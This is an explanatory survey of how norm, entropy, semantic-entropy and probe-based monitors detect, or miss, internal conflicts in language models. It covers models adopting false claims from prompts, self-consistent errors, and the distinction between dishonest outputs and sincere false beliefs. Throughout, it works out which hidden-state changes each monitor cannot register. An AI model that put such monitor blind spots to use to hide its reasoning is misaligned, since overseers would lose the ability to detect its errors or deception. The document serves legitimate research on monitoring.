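# Scalar and directional signals for detecting conflicts inside language models

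## Hidden states, monitors and conflicts

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it uses to assign a probability to every possible next token. People who run these models build monitors to detect wrong answers and harmful actions. These programs track the text, the probabilities or the hidden states and raise an alarm when they detect a problem. The monitors that need the least computation use a single readily available number, such as a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Others look for a particular pattern in the hidden state. The two approaches can give different results when the hidden state contains evidence for one answer but the model writes another.

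In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) created that situation deliberately. They put 300 exam questions to three small open models and kept the ones each model got right. Then they asked again with false material in the prompt, such as a "new discovery" that contradicts the right answer, and kept the cases where the model changed its answer. Suppose a model says that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun. The user writes that astronomers have just found that Venus is closer, and asks again. The model now says Venus, in the same tone as before.

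A monitor can't tell from the wording of the second answer that it conflicts with the first. The probabilities may not reveal the conflict either. If the model first puts 94% on "Mercury" and later 94% on "Venus", a measure of how confident it is can be the same both times. The monitor would then have to rely on the hidden state, which would help only if the first answer left a trace there.

### From hidden state to next token

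Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer, the standard design for these models. Each token enters as a vector of d numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Small models have about a dozen layers; Llama 3.1 405B has 126, and its vectors hold 16,384 numbers each. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, so an early contribution can in principle remain alongside a later one that points in a different direction.

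After the last layer comes a normalisation step, which brings the vector to a standard size. The textbook version, layer norm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. The unembedding matrix then gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. For RMSNorm, Zhang and Lin write the logit of token y as

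logit(y) = (h / ‖h‖) · w_y

Here h is the final hidden state, ‖h‖ is its norm, and w_y is the unembedding vector for token y, with the constant factors included. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so a token's logit is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's vector.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

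p(y) = exp(logit(y)) / Σ_v exp(logit(v))

With only three possible tokens and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%.

Researchers can also apply the unembedding and softmax to a middle layer's hidden state to see which token would get the highest probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe this method, called the logit lens, as useful but imperfect, because the middle layers were not trained to be read this way.

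### Scalar signals

The most common scalar signal is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

High entropy should mean that the model is undecided. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.27 (with natural logarithms), while three equally likely tokens would give 1.10. Top-token confidence, the largest single probability, is a cruder measure of the same thing. In this example it is 0.94.

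An answer usually contains many tokens, so a detector needs a way to summarise uncertainty across them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tests six ways, including the highest entropy at any token, the mean entropy, the lowest top-token confidence and the average gap between the two leading tokens. The choice can matter a good deal. *HaluNet* (2025) points out that uncertainty may be confined to a few tokens, such as a name or a date, and that an average would dilute it. It also distinguishes the likelihood of the tokens the model wrote, which measures confidence in those tokens, from entropy, which also takes the alternatives into account.

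Token entropy has an awkward property for whole answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different outputs though they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got around this by sampling ten answers to the same question and grouping the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. Semantic entropy is then

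SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c or, in a simpler variant, its share of the samples. One of their examples is a model that sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. A five-five split would score 0.69, a nine-one split 0.33, and ten answers that agree would score zero, whether or not they are true. The signal is meant to catch answers that change with the random seed.

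Activation norm is the odd one out, because it comes from the hidden state and not from the output:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

What the norm should indicate is less clear. Zhang and Lin list norm-based metrics among the tools safety protocols use to detect uncertainty or confusion. But *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that typical norms depend on the architecture, so absolute values aren't comparable across models. It also treats the norm as a kind of energy, distinct from confidence.

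A mechanism does link the two, though. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write into directions that the unembedding ignores. That raises the norm, and the final normalisation then shrinks all the logits together. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4, 0), with norm 5, and the unembedding ignores the third entry. Adding 12 there gives (3, 4, 12), with norm 13. Every logit falls to 5/13 of its old value. The top prediction stays the same, but its probability drops from the 94% in the earlier example to 65%. Strictly, the logits shrink because the hidden state turns towards the ignored direction, rather than because of the larger norm itself. Doubling all three entries would also raise the norm, but the normalisation would cancel the change and leave the logits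 as they were.

### Probes and subspace monitors

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a vector with as many entries as the hidden state and b is a constant. Often a squashing function then maps the score to a probability between 0 and 1. The training step finds w and b from labelled examples. Goel and colleagues started from 500 arithmetic problems with several steps. For each problem they prepared a clean context and a copy with a wrong intermediate result planted in it, ran both through a model, saved the hidden states and labelled them 0 and 1. Logistic regression then looked for the w that best separates the two groups. They repeated this at every layer and scored each probe on examples left out of its training. Because the two contexts in a pair share everything except the planted value and its consequences, the probe can't do well just by learning which problems are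 hard.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) argues for linear probes because they recover only what the hidden state already encodes linearly, whereas a larger network might compute the answer from other information in the state. However, linear probes miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly.

The score w · h grows with the norm of h, so *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested whether probes partly rely on the norm. It trained probes on raw hidden states, on states rescaled to length one, and on the norm alone. For the concepts it tested, rescaling barely reduced accuracy, and the norm-only probes stayed close to chance. This held even for Gemma models, whose norms vary a lot.

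A subspace monitor uses several directions at once. *U-Space* (2026) normalises the hidden state of each token in the model's reasoning and takes its dot product with C directions, one for each category of uncertainty. The softplus function then pushes negative values towards zero, so that a strong reading in one category doesn't cancel against an opposite reading in another, and the monitor combines the results into one score. Softplus also keeps the monitor from reducing to a single direction, since a fixed weighted sum of the C dot products would equal one dot product with a combined vector. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that its own projection does reduce in this way, so it restricts w during training but adds nothing when the probe runs. The choice of directions can still matter. In tests of the subspace monitor *HARP* (2025), detection got significantly worse with random directions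 or no projection.

Like entropy, all of these monitors produce a single number, because an alarm needs one to compare with a threshold. But a scalar signal uses only the output probabilities or ignores the hidden state's direction, while a probe or subspace monitor measures the hidden state's position along directions learned or chosen for the purpose. Some designs combine the two, such as *U-Space*, which multiplies its directional score by the entropy of the output.

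### Conflict, ignorance and false belief

A representational conflict is a hidden state that carries evidence for two incompatible answers or actions, though the output may show only one. The Venus case may be what *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Two retrieved documents can also contradict each other, and a model's stored knowledge can be inconsistent, so that it gives different answers when a question is rephrased.

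We say "candidate" because a correct answer to the neutral question shows that the model can produce "Mercury", but not that the hidden state behind "Venus" still contains anything pointing to Mercury. Checking that requires examining the hidden state, and much of the dispute about directional monitors is over what is found there. A model in conflict may also be right, for example when it follows an up-to-date document over its outdated training data.

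Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers, where conflict must be distinguished from similar conditions. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the correct knowledge and whether it is certain of its wrong answer.

| Has the correct knowledge? | Certain of the wrong answer? | Name in *HACK* |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Certainty misalignment |
| Yes | No | Hesitation |
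| No | Yes | Uninformed guess |
| No | No | Informed hedging |

A confident conflict would fall in the first row. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) counts a case as one when the model knows the answer, gives a wrong one to the prompt in question, and does so with certainty above a set threshold. Because certainty is itself a scalar signal, a detector built on the same score will miss these cases by construction. The more useful result is therefore how common they are, which Simhi and colleagues put at anywhere from 9% to 43%.

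Whether the model knows a fact is the harder condition to test. Simhi and colleagues label a fact as known only if the model consistently answers direct questions about it correctly. They then look for equivalent prompts that lead the model to make an error. To check the labels, they used steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards true answers. Steering should help only if the model knows the fact. It cut errors by up to 22% for facts labelled as known and by less than 8% for facts labelled as unknown. This supports the labels but doesn't show that they are free of errors.

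Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a more lenient test. They re-ask each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings, and count the knowledge as accessible if any answer is correct. They then call the original error a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" though they know it was Noah. If every attempt fails and no answer expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Because one correct answer is enough, some "known" facts may be lucky guesses: for the median semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases produced a correct answer in one model and 13% in the other. Some knowledge may also be wrongly counted as inaccessible, since a thirty-first paraphrase might have worked. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count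 of confabulations as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

(Readers who go to the papers should watch the word "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change with the random seed, which is close to the reverse.)

Ignorance, then, means that the model contains no correct answer. Zhang and Lin contrast it with "forced compliance", where the model contains the correct answer but bypasses it. Ordinary uncertainty differs from both. The model has several possible answers, as its probabilities or wording show, and it may or may not have the relevant knowledge.

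Of the cases that resemble a conflict, a sincerely held false belief is the hardest to tell apart from one by the model's output alone. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish models that are consistently wrong because their training data repeated a misconception from models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward. Simhi and colleagues similarly distinguish dishonesty, where the answer departs from the model's internal "beliefs", from plain non-truthfulness. If a model learned only that the answer is Venus, its output and its hidden state agree, so even a monitor that works perfectly has no conflict to detect.

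### Scoring a monitor

Most comparisons of monitors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn sick person scores higher on the test than a randomly drawn healthy one. For a monitor, it is the probability that a randomly drawn bad case scores higher than a randomly drawn good one.

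AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one good case in which the bad case gets the higher score. Suppose a monitor gives three bad cases the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good cases 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case at 0.9 scores higher than all four good ones, and the other two each score higher than three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A score well below 0.5 means that the signal carries information but tends to rank good cases above bad ones. Goel and colleagues saw this with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, where peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.308 because contexts with planted errors led to less entropic output than clean ones.

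AUROC does not reflect how rare the bad cases are. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the good ones. It will raise about 55 false alarms for each bad conversation it catches, even though its AUROC may look excellent.

A probe's score also applies only to the label being predicted. The probes of Goel and colleagues scored above 0.98 on all five model variants at telling corrupted contexts from clean ones, while the best output signal on any variant reached 0.694. The same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer.

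## What each kind of signal cannot register

A monitor turns a hidden state into a score, and many different states get the same score. When the model moves between two such states, the score doesn't change, so no threshold can detect the move. For the norm, the states that share a score form a sphere around the origin. For entropy, they are all the states whose next-token probabilities are equally spread out, whichever token is most likely. For a linear probe, they form a hyperplane, a flat surface on which w · h is constant.

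Hidden states with the same norm lie on a sphere, and those with the same linear probe score lie on a hyperplane. For a hidden state of d numbers, both surfaces have d − 1 dimensions, so either signal leaves d − 1 independent ways to change the state without changing the score. In Llama 3.1 405B, where each hidden state has 16,384 numbers, that leaves 16,383. A probe has an advantage over the norm only because someone chose its direction w so that the changes they care about affect the score. Each additional independent direction removes one more way for the state to change undetected.

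*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that some detectors that work on attention can't register the direction in which information flows. Attention is the step in which a token draws information from earlier ones, and its weights form a matrix. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns reverses the direction of flow but doesn't change the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors. Any detector that uses only those values therefore gives both matrices the same score, and this holds for two published hallucination detectors, LapEigvals and the attention branch of LLM-Check. Features that ignore direction still carried information, reaching AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 in tests that controlled for answer length. An invariance proof identifies cases that a signal can't separate, but finding out how common they are requires measurement.

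### Rescaling and turning

Pure rescaling is the simplest change to analyse. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square,

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If we multiply h by a positive number c, the root mean square also grows by c, and the two cancel:

c·h / RMS(c·h) = h / RMS(h)

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes the division as placing every state on a sphere of radius √d, so doubling the final hidden state leaves the logits almost unchanged. The small difference comes from a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. A norm monitor could therefore raise an alarm over a change that barely affects the model's output.

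Zhang and Lin derive what does move a logit. For a small update Δ to the final state, and with ĥ for the state divided by its norm,

change in logit(y) ≈ [Δ · w_y − (ĥ · Δ)(ĥ · w_y)] / ‖h‖

The subtracted term removes the part of Δ that lies along h, so an update can change a logit only if it changes the direction of h. If Δ = −βh, for example, the update only shortens h, and the bracket becomes −β h · w_y + β h · w_y = 0.

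This applies to the final layer. In earlier layers, each block takes a normalised copy of the hidden state as input but adds its output to the original, so the same output turns a long state less than a short one. Length can therefore matter indirectly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compared two steering methods that reach the same direction, one of which then restores the original norm. Restoring the norm wasn't always more stable for large turns.

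The opposite case is a change that turns the state without altering its length. Expanding the square gives

‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

so the norm stays the same exactly when 2h · Δ = −‖Δ‖². The update has to point slightly backwards along h to make up for the length it adds sideways. An exactly perpendicular update does lengthen the state, but not by much if it is small. One that is a fifth as long as the state adds only 2% to the norm, while one of equal length adds 41%. So a norm monitor may have little to work with even when the condition doesn't hold exactly.

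In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) changed the direction of models' hidden states while keeping their norm fixed. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" and let them reason before answering. They then took a hidden state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, added it at regular intervals while the model wrote, and rescaled each result to its original norm. The final answer flipped in 28% of cases. Adding random noise of matched size flipped the answer in 4.6% of cases, and adding a hidden state unrelated to either answer flipped it in 6.5%. The norm was fixed only at the layer and tokens where they intervened, so it could still have changed in later layers.

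### Four states with the same norm

A small example shows how the signals differ. Suppose a hidden state has four numbers. The unembedding uses the first three as the logits for "Mercury", "Venus" and "Mars" and discards the fourth. All the states below have a norm of √22, so the normalisation divides each by the same amount, and we can fold that constant into the unembedding.

| State | Top token | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Reading on (1, −1, 0, 0) | Reading on (0, 0, 0, 1) |
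|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 1, 1, 2) | Mercury | 0.91 | 0.37 | 3 | 2 |
| B = (1, 4, 1, 2) | Venus | 0.91 | 0.37 | −3 | 2 |
| C = (2.915, 2.915, 1, 2) | Mercury and Venus tie | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| D = (4, 1, 1, −2) | Mercury | 0.91 | 0.37 | 3 | −2 |

If the model starts at A, moving to B, C or D does not change the norm. For the move to B, Δ is (−3, 3, 0, 0), so 2h · Δ is −18 and ‖Δ‖² is 18, which cancel as the condition requires.

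Entropy registers only the move from A to C. It depends on the probabilities but not on which token has which, so swapping the probabilities of Mercury and Venus doesn't change it. The size of the turn doesn't matter much either, since entropy misses B and D, which are 54 and 50 degrees from A, but registers C, which is only 27 degrees away. Adding the norm wouldn't help detect B or D, because both have the same norm and entropy as A.

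Of the three moves, the direction (1, −1, 0, 0), which measures Mercury against Venus, registers only B and C, and the direction (0, 0, 0, 1) registers only D. Together they register all three, but we picked them knowing what the moves would be. The number of directions a monitor needs for a real model has to be determined empirically.

An entropy monitor can detect a change that preserves the norm, as C shows. It misses the change only if the new output distribution has the same entropy as the old one (B) or the change lies in directions that don't affect the logits (D).

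Zhang and Lin found that two of their three models kept a stable norm when they adopted a false claim from the prompt, and they infer that the models adopted it with high confidence. The norm alone doesn't show this, because a model that moved from A to C would also keep its norm, yet it would lose much of its Mercury logit and sometimes answer "Venus". Entropy would register that change, so one has to measure the entropy of the answers to rule it out.

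Real models can produce different outputs with about equal confidence. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered some correctly, refused others and made up answers to the rest. The five most confident made-up answers averaged about 0.95 probability per token, and the refusals were also high-confidence. A probe on the hidden state before the first answer token separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

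However, a direction that separates one pair of outcomes may be of little use for separating another. Kazei trained probes on the same model to predict whether an answer would be correct, and the probes beat a classifier that used only features of the question by at most about three percentage points.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Semantic entropy fails to distinguish a different set of states because it compares whole answers. It is zero whenever all the samples agree, so ten samples of "Venus" get the same score as ten samples of "Mercury".

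A model can give the same answer in every sample even when it assigns some probability to other answers. How often this happens depends partly on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At state B, "Venus" has a probability of 0.91 at a temperature of 1, so 15 samples would all agree about 24% of the time. Many studies use a lower temperature. At 0.5, the logits double to 2, 8 and 2, the probability of "Venus" rises above 0.99, and 15 samples would all agree about 93% of the time.

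Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used exactly those settings in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as the model's most likely answer. When Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

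We should expect AUROCs below 0.5. If every error scores zero, errors can at best tie with correct answers, and they score lower than any correct answer that varies. Ties count as half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 unless the detector draws fresh samples and some of them differ.

Tan and colleagues found that other detectors also got worse on self-consistent errors, though less so. For the same model and questions, token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63 and a hidden-state probe from 0.92 to 0.79. Some of these errors may be false beliefs, in which case the hidden state would contain no conflict for the probe to detect. Reading the hidden states of a second model as it processed the answer raised the probe's score to 0.87, which makes sense if different models tend to hold different false beliefs.

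*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Mean semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), as expected, but the spread within each group was larger than the gap between them, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes on the same task reached 0.77 to 0.92.

Other scalar signals may still detect the error. Softmax gives the same probabilities if we add a constant to every logit, so (4, 1, 1) and (7, 4, 4) both give 0.91 for the top token. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that this discards useful information, because larger logits may indicate that the model was trained on more relevant data. Their score averages the negative logits of the tokens the model wrote, so the top token scores −4 in the first case and −7 in the second. On questions where every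 sample agreed, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, while their score reached a modest 0.59 to 0.67 without using a learned direction.

Token probability can also help distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records it alongside semantic entropy because a model may repeat a wrong answer while giving its tokens low probability. It isn't clear that this is reliable for models that reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models of two sizes with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

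The same experiment suggests that repeated errors matter more for reasoning models. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning on, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. When the comparisons were limited to problems that both modes got wrong repeatedly, it rose in all nine that had enough data. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the total number of repeated errors did not necessarily rise.

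Token entropy can also miss cases that semantic entropy detects. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a half-billion-parameter model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, which is a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats. The two values can't describe the same distribution, because if nearly all the probability were on "D", five samples would almost always be five Ds. The sampling presumably used different settings, such as a higher temperature. The example still shows that near-zero token entropy in one output doesn't guarantee the same answer under other conditions.

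### Neurons that link the norm to confidence

The four-state example held the norm fixed. If the norm can vary, a change in an ignored direction can affect the output through the normalisation, as with the entropy neurons described earlier. The norm and the entropy then both change, although the top answer stays the same.

Researchers first noticed these neurons in GPT-2's last layer because they had large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights that do nothing. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's hidden state by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The neurons write almost entirely into roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, where the response drops to almost nothing.

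To check that the effect works through the normalisation, the researchers set a neuron to its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated this with the normalisation's scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and sometimes most of it. One neuron was especially active when GPT-2 was repeating earlier text, which it does with high confidence. Holding that neuron at its average activation cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less certain.

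Later work supports the mechanism but limits its importance. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 with the normalisation removed. Disabling the top three entropy neurons clearly affected the original model's loss but hardly affected the modified model's. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Their confidence changes considerably during that training, so something else must explain the change.

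In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge. They used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. One small model, Phi-1.5, then switched its answer from "English" to "Japanese". Across five models, the intervention changed which source the answer came from in only 1% of prompts or fewer, but this was still more than when the same was done to at least 91% of random sets of neurons. Shrinking all logits by the same factor can't change which token has the highest logit, so the switches suggest that the neurons' small direct effects on individual logits also matter.

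A change like the one from A to D would also have to lie in the ignored directions. To leave both the norm and the logits unchanged, the ignored part of the state must keep its length. If that part is a single number, it can only change by flipping its sign. Tighidet and colleagues count 96 nearly ignored directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, so the part of the state in those directions can rotate in many ways without changing length.

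*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) split the last token's hidden state into the part the unembedding responds to strongly and the remainder. The remainder predicted whether the answer was correct, but adding it to the other part barely improved the prediction. A monitor for correctness therefore doesn't seem to need the directions that the unembedding responds to only weakly, though a monitor for evidence supporting a suppressed answer might.

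### Why measuring a conflict takes two readings

So far the question has been whether a signal changes when the state does. A representational conflict is harder to measure, because it requires evidence for two answers at once. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues score it as

c = p · q · (1 − |p − q|)

where p and q say how strongly the hidden state encodes each answer, from 0 to 1. To get these readings, they insert the hidden state into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the resulting text names the answer. They do this for the states at many layers, and p is the share of layers from which they can recover the answer.

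The product makes c zero if either answer is absent, and the last factor lowers c when one answer dominates. Two readings of 0.8 give a c of 0.64, readings of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.11, and readings of 0.8 and 0 give zero.

A probe that measures one answer against the other can't distinguish conflict from ignorance, because the difference p − q is zero both when the answers are equally strong and when both are missing. In the four-number example, the projection onto the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) is 0 at C, where the model is split between Mercury and Venus, and also at (1, 1, 4, 2), where it confidently answers "Mars".

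Adding the readings works better, but only if they are all-or-nothing. With graded readings, the pair (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, so it can't be higher there than at both ends. The score c, by contrast, is 0.25 at the halfway point and zero at each end. A monitor therefore has to keep the two readings separate until it combines them.

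The readings also have to come from the hidden states. If we apply the formula to the output probabilities at B, with 0.05 for Mercury and 0.91 for Venus, c is below 0.01. These probabilities show no sign of a conflict, because Mercury's is no higher than Mars's. Since the final state favours "Venus" so clearly, any evidence for "Mercury" would have to lie in directions of that state that barely affect the Mercury logit, in earlier layers, or at earlier tokens.

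Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did find such evidence in the opposite case, where the model resists a false claim. The false answer was strongly encoded while the model reasoned in 64% of these cases, but it had left no trace in the logits by the time the model answered. Someone who looked only at the final logits would conclude that the model had rejected the claim without any conflict.

The paper says that a high reading doesn't mean the model endorses the answer. A model that writes "the user says New York, but that is wrong" will encode New York while rejecting it, and the method counts this as encoding. So c measures whether two candidates are present together, which is necessary for a conflict but may also happen when a model only discusses both.

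### Failure types and signals

The table lists which signals can register each kind of change or error. The entries for directional signals assume that the monitor uses suitable directions and normalises the state first.

| Change or error | Norm | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | One direction | Separate readings for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state rescaled, same output | Yes | No | No | No | No |
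| Equally confident switch to another answer, same norm | No | No | No, if samples are equally varied | Yes, if it separates the two answers | Yes |
| Model torn between two answers, same norm | No | Yes | Yes, if samples differ | Partly: a difference also reads zero when both are absent | Yes |
| Change only where the unembedding doesn't look, same norm | No | No | No | Only if it points there | Only if one of them points there |
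| Confidence lowered by entropy neurons, same top answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if samples vary more | Yes, as a weaker reading | Yes, as weaker readings |
| Same wrong answer in every sample, with evidence for the right one inside | Not reliably | Only if token probabilities are spread out | No | Yes, if it picks up that evidence | Yes, if they pick up both |
| Same wrong answer in every sample, learned as true | Not reliably | Only if token probabilities are spread out | No | No conflict to find | No conflict to find |

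## Measurements of hidden states under conflict

The geometry shows which changes in a hidden state a norm or entropy monitor would miss, but not whether those changes occur in real models when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Researchers test this by running a model with and without the contradiction and comparing the hidden states. Most found that the state's direction changed considerably but its length barely changed. Fewer measured entropy, but those who did often found that it changed with the conflict.

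### Norms and cosines after a false claim

Zhang and Lin drew 300 multiple-choice exam questions, half from MMLU and half from the harder MMLU-Pro. They combined the questions with several framings that presented a wrong answer as a fact or as the preferred answer, to make 1,500 trials. They tested Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, and analysed only the trials in which the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

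For each remaining trial, they took the hidden state at the last token in every layer, once without the false claim (h) and once with it (h′). The difference Δ = h′ − h is the change that came with the claim. They wanted to decide between two explanations for the correct token's loss:

- **Dilution.** The claim makes the state longer, and the normalisation then shrinks whatever supported the correct token. This predicts that ‖h‖/‖h′‖ is well below 1.
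- **Orthogonal interference.** Δ is at roughly a right angle to the correct token's unembedding vector w and turns the state away from it. This predicts a cosine near 0 between Δ and w.

(The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by both norms. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions.)

| Model | ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖ | Change in norm with the false claim | Cosine of Δ and w | Angle |
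|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | +2% | −0.060 | 93° |
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −1% | −0.115 | 97° |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −6% | −0.146 | 98° |

The correct token's logit fell sharply in all three models, mostly in the last fifth of the layers and often from strongly positive to around zero. The norm grew only in Llama, so Zhang and Lin reject dilution as a general explanation. They then regressed the drop in the logit on the cosine, which accounted for about nine tenths of the variation (R² of 0.90 for Qwen and 0.87 for GLM).

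They go further in their conclusion, arguing that the models leave the truth intact and merely bypass it. They say a model can do this in a "high-norm, low-entropy state", and that safety therefore requires "vectorial monitoring".

### From stable norms to vectorial monitoring

The correct token's logit is itself a dot product with w, so we can work out what the measurements imply. With θ for the angle between Δ and w, the new logit is exactly

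logit′ = (‖h‖ / ‖h′‖) · (logit + ‖Δ‖ ‖w‖ cos θ / ‖h‖)

If Δ were exactly orthogonal to w, the second term would vanish, and at the average norm ratios the logit would fall by 2% in Llama and rise by 6% in GLM. The collapse must therefore come from the slightly negative cosines. This rules out dilution as the main cause even in Llama, where Zhang and Lin accept it. "Orthogonal interference" is also a misleading name, because the interference lowers the logit only to the extent that it isn't orthogonal.

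A small cosine can do this because w is long. Suppose h has a norm of 1, w has a norm of 100, and the correct token starts with a logit of 20, so the cosine between h and w is 0.2. If Δ is as long as h, a cosine of −0.115 between Δ and w takes 11.5 off the logit, more than half of it. That cosine is large relative to the 0.2 that produced the right answer, even though it is small on a scale from −1 to 1.

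Unrelated vectors also usually have cosines near zero. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine is typically about 0.016 from zero (one divided by the square root of 4,096). Llama's cosine of −0.060 is almost four times as far from zero, so Δ does seem to oppose the correct token slightly. But Zhang and Lin stress that their cosines are distinct from −1, which is true of nearly any pair of vectors.

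The regression's fit follows partly from the formula, which makes the drop in the logit equal to −cos θ multiplied by ‖Δ‖ ‖w‖ / ‖h‖ when the norm ratio is close to 1. An R² of 0.90 mostly shows that this multiplier didn't vary much. It would be just as high if the model had retained no information about the right answer.

Δ is defined as the difference between h′ and h, so the equation h′ = h + Δ holds whether or not the right answer survives in h′. Settling whether it survives would require a separate attempt to read the right answer from h′. Zhang and Lin's closest measurement is the correct token's logit, which fell sharply.

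The claim that these signals can be used for monitoring has the least support. Zhang and Lin describe measuring norms, cosines and correct-token logits, but they don't describe measuring entropy or comparing detectors. They infer low entropy from the stable norm, but a stable norm can't establish that entropy is low. They also dropped the trials in which the model resisted the false claim, so they can't tell whether the cosine would differ in those trials. Adding harmless text would also change the hidden state, but they don't describe a control for this.

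The cosine would also be hard to use in a monitor, because Zhang and Lin needed the correct token and a second run without the false claim to compute it. If the correct token were already available, the monitor could just compare it with the output. Zhang and Lin suggest using "known truth directions" instead, but someone would have to learn these from other questions and show that they also work on new ones.

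The measurements support the narrower claim that a model can switch to a false answer with little change in norm. They do not show whether entropy would have detected the switch.

### Right and wrong answers read by the model

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) used a teacher-forced test, in which the model reads a prepared answer instead of writing its own. The 300 queries came from transport regulation, medicine and finance. One asks which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, with 911 as the right answer and the British 999 as the wrong one. Marín recorded the hidden state after the query alone, after the right answer and after the wrong answer, then subtracted the first state from each of the other two to get a displacement vector for each answer.

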